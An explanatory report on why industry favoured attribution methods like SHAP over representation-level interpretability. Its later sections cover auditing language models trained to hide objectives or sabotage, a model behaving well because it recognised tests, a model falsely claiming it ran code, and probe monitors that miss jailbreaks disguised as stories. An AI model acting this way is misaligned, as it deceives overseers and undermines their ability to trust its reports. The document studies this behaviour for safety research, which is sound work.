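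Timing also makes it less likely that TCAV was passed over for being unreliable. Pfau and colleagues did not publish the high false positive rates they found for TCAV until 2021, so those results cannot explain why the organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' earlier study had not deployed it. Companies could have found problems in their own trials, but the trials described in that study were of LIME and influence functions, not TCAV.

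Companies did not necessarily give up attribution when they learned about its problems. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), co-written by researchers at the company Arthur, proposed training models so that different attribution methods agree more often. This could confuse users less, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

Shapley values may have reassured buyers because they come with a mathematical proof, although the proof doesn't guarantee that the values will reveal a hidden flaw or that people will understand them. In Krishna and colleagues' study, practitioners chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons were that it suited tabular data (36%) and was familiar (25%), while 14% thought it was a better algorithm overall. The study didn't cover the managers who buy software, and the proof may have mattered more to them.

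Cost is a better justification for passing over these methods, because a cheap method can be worth using even if it often fails. Suppose a useful explanation is worth $10,000 to a company, and two methods each have a 30% chance of providing one. The expected benefit is $3,000, so a method that costs $1,000 is worth trying and one that costs $5,000 is not. If the chance rose to 80%, the expected benefit would be $8,000 and both would be worth trying. This example leaves out the harm a wrong explanation can do, but it shows how equal unreliability could discourage companies more from using TCAV, the more expensive method, than from using SHAP.

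## Which questions about mechanisms and objectives did attribution leave unexamined?

Even a perfectly reliable attribution that took little compute would not explain how a network computes its output. It also might not reveal the network's objective, the goal its behaviour consistently serves across situations, which may differ from what its designers intended.

### Different mechanisms, identical scores

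Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and argued that every attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance. This condition requires a method to give identical attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, however different their internals are.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argued that attribution assigns credit for an output to the input features, which has nothing to do with how the network is built. Training can reach different weights that compute the same function, depending on where it starts, and the paper held that explanations should not differ for that reason.

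The condition makes sense for dividing credit, but it guarantees that an attribution says nothing about which of several equivalent mechanisms produced the output. Consider a network that returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. It can use relu, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, in either of these ways:

- **Network 1:** max(a, b) = b + relu(a − b)
- **Network 2:** max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a)

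Network 1 starts with b and adds any amount by which a exceeds b. Network 2 starts with a and adds any amount by which b exceeds a. The table compares them for a = 3 and b = 1, with a baseline of zero for both inputs.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | relu(3 − 1) = 2 | relu(1 − 3) = 0 |
| Output | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Shapley values of a and b | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
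| Integrated gradients of a and b | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Output without the hidden unit | 1 | 3 |

In the Shapley calculation, a adds 3 to the output if it enters first and 2 if it enters second, for an average of 2.5, while b adds 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. Integrated gradients raises both inputs in proportion from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Because a stays larger than b, only changes in a affect the output, so a gets all 3 points. The two methods divide the credit differently, but neither distinguishes between the networks.

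The difference between the networks can affect their outputs only if someone edits or retrains them. Removing the hidden unit reduces Network 1's output to 1 but leaves Network 2's at 3. If an engineer trained both networks further on this example with a new target, the hidden unit's weights would change in Network 1 but not in Network 2, where the unit is inactive. The networks would then no longer be equivalent, which the engineer could not have predicted from their identical attributions.

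SHAP satisfies implementation invariance, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), but Sundararajan and colleagues showed that some methods do not. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer, can give equivalent networks different attributions. GradCAM also depends on the network's internals, because it uses a particular layer's activations. But all these methods score each pixel or region, and a user can't work out from those scores what the hidden units did.

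*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes a fuller kind of explanation, in which researchers break a system into parts, find out what each part does, and may then rebuild the system from that account. For Network 1, they would find that the hidden unit computes how far a exceeds b. Rabiza's main example from image recognition is the hand-written version of InceptionV1's curve detectors. The strategy may be harder to apply elsewhere in a network. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some concepts that people do not use, such as predictive patterns of texture. Researchers would have no ready name for the parts that represent such concepts.

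### What would happen if the input changed?

Attribution can also fail on questions that don't concern a model's internals, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing on such questions. Their co-authors included Kim and Koh, who had worked on TCAV and concept bottleneck models.

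The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the condition, already familiar from SHAP, that the scores add up to the prediction, counting from the baseline's average:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

Linearity here means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

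1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size normally meet this condition.

Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, and the score changes steadily between $20,000 and $80,000. An applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline consists of two people who earn $20,000 and $80,000.

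| Income | Score in the rising model | Score in the falling model |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 10 | 70 |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| $80,000 | 70 | 10 |

The baseline's average score is 40 in both models, so income gets 60 − 40 = 20 points in both. But a small raise would increase the applicant's score in the rising model and reduce it in the falling one.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with any score and any pair of local behaviours. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the model is rising or falling. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it recognises a falling model, taken over all falling models, and its specificity is the same for rising models. Then

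sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

In the worst case, a rule's rates of correctly classifying rising and falling models add up to no more than 1, which tossing a coin also achieves (0.5 + 0.5). A rule that correctly classifies every rising model at least 90% of the time must therefore misclassify some falling models about 90% of the time. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an x-ray.

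This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply if the user knows the model is simple, for example linear. Real networks might also have some regularity that makes attributions more informative. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard tabular and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were still close to random guessing at choosing which way to change a feature and at detecting the model's sensitivity to it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to chance.

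People disagree about gradients partly because they are asking different questions. Sundararajan and colleagues criticised gradients using the function f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from the baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients attributes that whole increase to x. But the gradient correctly answers a different question, whether a slightly larger x would raise the output.

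Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input many times and rerunning the model. Their theorem therefore gives a reason to doubt attribution, but not to look inside the network. A bank, for example, can find out how a higher income would affect the model's output without studying the network's units.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit, which applies when features are strongly correlated. Suppose a bank's model uses salary and total income, which are nearly interchangeable, and relies more on salary. Retraining could produce an equally accurate model that relies more on total income. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must then change. It can stay the same only if it misdescribes one of the models or leaves the two features unranked.

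### The coin and the wall

Changing the input can also reveal what goal a model has learned, if someone thinks of the right change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play the video game CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin.

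During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so the agent earned the same reward whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles. They called this goal misgeneralization, because the agent had kept its skills but pursued the wrong goal.

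An agent's success rate could hide the problem because it included coins reached by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reported that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random among moves to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidental.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins throughout the level.

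Explanations of training frames, the single images that the agent receives, might have revealed the wrong goal in a simple case. If the network's estimate of future reward depended only on the wall, a Shapley value would give the wall all the credit. But a network can combine the two signals. Let c be 1 if the coin is visible and 0 if not, and let w be the same for the wall. Three possible rules give identical explanations whenever the two appear together:

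| Rule for the estimate | Coin and wall together | Shapley values of coin and wall | Coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of c and w | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| Average of c and w | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ |
| Smaller of c and w | 1 | ½ and ½ | 0 |

The explanations do not show whether the network will assign value to a coin far from any wall. Even a high attribution score for the coin would not prove that the agent's objective is to reach it, since an agent heading for the end of the level could use the coin as a landmark.

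Langosco and colleagues tried attribution on their agent, which had an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. Gradient maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers concluded from the maps only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might matter too.

Experiments gave clearer answers. The critic's estimates did not differ significantly between images with and without a coin. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor's goal was apparently to move right, whereas the critic valued reaching the wall. A map of the critic could not have shown this difference, because the critic's output does not directly choose the agent's moves.

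### What a CoinRun agent's features revealed

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already studied the third of a CoinRun agent's five convolutional layers. They reduced the layer's activations to a few directions and used integrated gradients to divide the critic's estimate among these directions and their positions in the image. Attribution can thus help explain representations if researchers apply it to a hidden layer instead of the pixels.

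Some directions corresponded to objects in the game, including coins, enemies and buzzsaws. These directions helped explain some of the network's errors. In one frame, the critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation by editing the weights so that the next layer no longer received a chosen direction, v. To do this, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix

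P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes the part of any activation pattern that lies along v and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. After they removed the buzzsaw direction, the share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Failures from other causes hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the share rose to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

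The edits are good evidence about part of the agent's mechanism, and a heatmap over pixels could not have supplied it. But the analysis did not reveal the agent's objective. The coin direction usually raised the critic's estimate, as if the agent valued coins. Hilton and colleagues noticed that coins and long walls both appeared at the end of every level. They explained that if reaching the end should raise the estimate by two percentage points, the network could add one for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall.

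jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, later ran the published agent in levels where the coin had moved. It ignored the coin and went to the end. When they applied the same interpretability tools in these levels, the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate, and none of the features they found seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings.

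In a reply to the post, Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He added that the two studies used slightly different versions of the game, and that choosing the features from the altered levels might have affected the results. Still, studying the network's features in ordinary levels had not been enough to identify its goal. The clearest evidence of that goal came from moving the coin, which required no access to the network's internals.

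### Finding shortcuts across a dataset

Researchers who used attribution sometimes asked what a model had learned in general. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for models that get the right answer for the wrong reason. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it.

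Their method, SpRAy, computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class and measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is. It then groups similar heatmaps into clusters, and a person inspects each cluster to work out what strategy it represents. For a classifier's "horse" class, they found four strategies:

1. detecting a horse and rider;
2. detecting a source tag, a line of text identifying where the picture came from, in upright pictures;
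3. detecting hurdles and other signs of horse riding;
4. detecting a source tag in wide pictures.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This classifier was not a neural network, so shortcuts are not unique to models with learned layers.

Clustering also revealed that a neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square. This padding was usually a uniform blue, like the sky. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

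Heatmaps of an agent playing a pinball video game showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the table, which a real pinball machine would have penalised.

Attribution research therefore did examine some model-wide questions. SpRAy could have helped a company such as Organization B, whose engineers considered grouping their heatmaps of drivers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy with a score that ranks classes by how likely they are to involve a shortcut.

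Clustering heatmaps can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut sets some images apart from the rest. The source tag stood out because most horse images lacked one. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always beside the wall, so clustering might have put every image of the end of a level in the same group. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledged that an ideal explanation would "extract the whole causal chain from input to output" and that no such explanation was yet available.

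A fixed credit classifier raises few questions about objectives. Its developers have chosen what it should predict, and it scores each application without taking a series of actions to bring something about. It may rely on a shortcut, such as an applicant's address, but a lender can look for that by changing inputs and checking results for different groups. Most of the deployed uses that Bhatt and colleagues tabulated were scoring or classification systems of this kind, so their owners lost little by not asking about objectives.

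### Auditing models with hidden objectives

The question is more pressing for language models that hold long conversations and carry out tasks as agents. In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that Anthropic had trained the model to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic found the model useful for evaluating auditing techniques, and Sheshadri and Gupta's team later released a replica for others to use.

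Asking such a model about its objective may not reveal it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that, in a baseline test, the replica never admitted to exploiting the biases. The biases were also fictional, so an outsider reading the model's answers would not have recognised the biases as mistakes that a reward model favoured.

A model that does not hide its aims is easier to audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide that they were doing so. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three of these models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

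*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a larger set of language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. The 56 models covered every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of training in the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An AI agent questioned each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

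| Tools available to the investigating agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the agent's tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

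The three most successful tools did not require access to the models' activations. They used a second AI model to generate a wide range of prompts, much as the CoinRun researchers had varied the position of the coin. Sparse autoencoders, which search a layer's activations for meaningful directions, helped little with any type of model.

Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

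These results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could uncover useful evidence without helping the investigating agent. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or failed to form a useful hypothesis from the evidence. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and its sparse autoencoder tool examined one layer while the model under investigation processed 50 general prompts. A more capable investigator, or one that chose its own prompts and layers, might learn more from the same technique.

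## What does later use by AI laboratories show about the causes?

Most of the factors that might explain why lenders and insurers in 2019 chose attribution don't apply to the companies that build large language models. These companies have access to their models' weights and activations, their inputs are text instead of tables, and they worry about what a model might do across millions of conversations. If data, access and demand held representation-level methods back, these companies should have adopted those methods, while banks, insurers and hospitals should have changed little.

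By 2026 the first half of that prediction had partly come true. Anthropic and Google were running classifiers on their models' activations in public products, and Anthropic was examining new models' internal representations before releasing them. But the products used simple detectors rather than the sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses in which researchers had invested heavily.

### From concept vectors to probes

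The detectors are probes, like those that language researchers had used since 2016, and the simplest kind is linear. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about making biological weapons. A linear probe learns weights w and a constant b, and gives each prompt the score

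p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the layer's activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens in the simplest version, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer has two units, w is (0.6, 0.8) and b is −9. A prompt with activations (5, 10) gets 11 − 9 = 2, which σ turns into 0.88. A prompt with activations (5, 2) gets 4.6 − 9 = −4.4, which σ turns into about 0.01.

Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier to obtain a CAV. The vector w, scaled to length one, is a CAV for "asks about biological weapons". TCAV uses only the CAV's direction to test whether moving the layer's activations that way would change the network's output. A probe instead uses the classifier's prediction, which indicates whether the layer encodes the concept for a given input, but not whether the model uses the concept.

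This makes a probe much easier to check than a TCAV score, because anyone with labelled prompts can count the probe's mistakes. Entanglement is also less of a problem. If a weapons probe partly responds to ordinary chemistry, the overlap matters only if the probe flags harmless chemistry questions, and a developer can test for that.

The drawback of a probe is that it doesn't explain its output, a number that triggers a block or a second check. The spread of probes therefore shows that companies found a use for their models' representations, but it doesn't show that they wanted explanations of them.

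### Why probes were cheap

The main alternative to a probe is to have a second language model read every conversation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise running costs by about 25%. A probe reuses activations that the main model already computes. In the researchers' tests, the better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. The researchers put the cost of the cheapest probe at 0.1% of the main model's, but only as an illustration, because the real figure was confidential.

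A company can also use both, with the probe deciding which conversations the expensive classifier reads. The total cost is then

C = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ the cost of the second classifier and f the share of traffic that the probe passes on. If the probe adds 0.1%, the classifier 25% and the probe passes on 4% of traffic, the total is 0.1 + 0.04 × 25 = 1.1%.

Anthropic's figures are similar. Its first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement in which a linear probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger system that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The replacement added about 1% to computing costs and, in a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused 0.05% of harmless queries.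 Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability. These results are for the whole system, so they do not show how well the first probe would do alone.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity. A probe screens all of Fable's traffic, and a trained language model examines whatever the probe flags. Representation-level methods were therefore no longer marginal at Anthropic, at least for detecting misuse.

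### Making probes work in Gemini

Google DeepMind had to develop probes further before they were fit for use on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain linear probe failed when users hid a harmful request in a very long prompt. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 1 while every other token scores 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 40 tokens, but about 0.00002 in a prompt of 900,000.

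One remedy, which Cunningham and colleagues had proposed, is to keep a running score,

Eₜ = ½ sₜ + ½ Eₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the score of token t, and to judge the prompt by the highest value the running score reaches. Three suspicious tokens in a row raise it from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, however long the prompt is. But a long prompt also contains many more places where a few harmless tokens might look suspicious.

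Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that transforms the activations with a small neural network, takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The table compares it with two linear probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt's text. The last column combines the error rates from nine tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

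| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, running score | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The selected probe was slightly worse than Flash but more than 10,000 times cheaper. Using Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain produced a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

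None of these detectors was reliable against a determined attacker. When another model rewrote harmful requests as parts of innocent-looking stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Google nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. It adopted a representation-level method despite its imperfect reliability, in a case where the method needed almost no compute to run and was backed up by a stronger system.

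Probes were still not standard among developers in late 2026. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) named three obstacles to wider adoption: probes were less accurate than language models, they could not show where in a conversation the harm occurred, and the software that runs language models did not openly support them. At the AI company Reflection AI, Alfano and colleagues trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. This probe carries information forward from token to token, so it no longer corresponds to a single direction, as a CAV does.

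When set to flag at most 5% of a challenging set of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6%. But using the probe required building it into the software that runs the model, which a customer who rents a model over the internet can't do.

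### Examining models before release

Some laboratory work is closer to what Kim and Olah had hoped for, because it investigates what a model represents and whether that affects its behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares the model's internal representations at different points in training and describes an experiment on its representations of being tested.

In that experiment, the model's behaviour alone had been misleading. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, explains that Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction, v, associated with being tested, and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations:

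h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

The direction came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, which makes it in effect a CAV with one example on each side. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that this simple method worked after more complicated ones had been useless.

The increase from 0% to 8% shows that the original score partly reflected the model's ability to recognise tests. The 8% does not estimate how often the released model misbehaves, because nobody outside the experiment uses the altered version. An attribution over the words of a test might have highlighted those that revealed it was a test, but researchers could not have used it to remove the representation and see how the model would then behave.

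Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It also searched training transcripts for signs that the model represented a grader without mentioning one.

Anthropic studied Claude Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description. An AI investigator used the descriptions to look for places where the model's internal representations differed from its words. In one coding session, the model wrote that a new version of a game's computer opponent "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run code. The description of the model's activations at that point included the words "never actually ran it in the session".

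The transcript alone showed that the claim was false. The description added evidence that the model represented the claim as false while making it, so this was probably not an honest mistake. But that evidence depends on the accuracy of the description, which another network wrote.

Anthropic mainly used the tool on conversations that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and found no signs of significant misalignment. The analysis fills about four of the system card's more than 200 pages. Most of the evidence about whether the model was safe still came from behavioural tests. Similarly, in the audits of models with hidden objectives, tools that used the models' internals added little beyond varied questioning.

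### The setback for sparse autoencoders

Probes need labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would remove this limitation by finding a model's concepts automatically. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether concepts found this way were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to a version of the language model Gemma 2. Some of the prompts were disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training.

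They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. They expected the autoencoder to do well on the second set, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful directions should be less likely to pick up accidental features of the training data than one that uses every activation.

The result was the reverse. An ordinary linear probe scored a perfect 1.0 on the training data and more than 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors using a single direction from the autoencoder could not fit the training data. With about 20 directions, they fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

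Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. They could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the model's concept of harmful intent, or whether the model had no such single concept and the probe was combining many weaker signals.

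The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of its best directions for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before training the final detectors, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though the probe outperformed it. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

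Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, but kept using them to explore unexplained behaviour. By December 2025 the team had also given up the goal of completely reverse engineering a network, the challenge Olah had set in 2020. It instead chose projects by whether they improved results on a measurable task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team acknowledged that it had spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately and sparsely, and had learned little from it.

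Later evidence supports the doubt about those measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

Google DeepMind kept using the method. On December 19, 2025, it released *Gemma Scope 2*, a free collection of interpretability tools for outside researchers that includes sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. According to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, the team said it had stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Few customers could have paid for this work themselves. Any company that runs a Gemma 3 model can now download the results, but it would still need staff who can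 interpret them.

### What banks, insurers and hospitals use

Outside AI laboratories, little seems to have changed by 2026, although the evidence comes from software and regulation rather than a new survey of users. Amazon still pointed customers to SHAP, Google Cloud and Seldon still offered no concept-based method, and US rules still did not require banks to examine what a model had learned to represent.

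Research shows a similar imbalance. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give feature importance as their example of explainable AI. They found 960 publications from 2024 on interpretable machine learning in the Web of Science database, but only 23 that combined the terms "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning". They point out that the second count is too low because many researchers publish on blogs or describe similar work in other words. However, it would have to be about 40 times higher to match the first.

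Current practice in insurance and medicine is much less certain. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed insurers about seven years ago, and the medical research on CAVs and saliency maps does not show what hospitals use in routine care. Even for banks, the evidence mainly concerns models that score applications or transactions, not generative models or agents.

Some of these institutions may now depend on representation-level methods they did not choose. For example, when an insurer's employees use Claude Fable 5.1, their text passes through Anthropic's probe, but the insurer receives only the model's answers and occasional refusals.

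### Money, staff and better tools

Besides differing from banks in their data, access and needs, laboratories have enormous computing budgets and employ the people who invent these methods. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have safety staff, who might have tried representation-level methods even without a commercial reason. Comparing laboratories with banks therefore can't show which of these differences led laboratories to use the methods.

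Better tools matter too. Network dissection and concept bottleneck models required people to label images, sometimes pixel by pixel. Alfano and colleagues had language models label all their training data, and Anthropic's investigator was a version of Claude. In 2019, a company that wanted to test for hundreds of concepts could not have delegated the work to language models.

Comparisons within a single company remove some of these differences. Google DeepMind worked on both probes and sparse autoencoders with the same staff, budget and access to its models. It put probes into Gemini and gave autoencoders a lower priority after finding that probes needed fewer resources and did better on a task it cared about. Resource needs and measured performance can explain that choice, but differences in access or budget cannot.

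Google uses activations to protect Gemini, but the service it sells for explaining customers' predictions has no concept-based method. Google's own researchers invented TCAV, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason. Differences in data and demand are a better explanation, since many of those customers have tabular data and want reasons for individual predictions. However, the two products come from different parts of a large company, and their managers may have had different priorities.

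Access alone was not enough in 2019 either. Organization B, which analysed video of drivers, had full access to its own networks and wanted explanations in terms of concepts, but it tried only heatmaps. A concept-based method would have added expense to a product that already worked, whereas at Anthropic, reading activations replaced most of the work of a screening system that had added 23.7% to computing costs.
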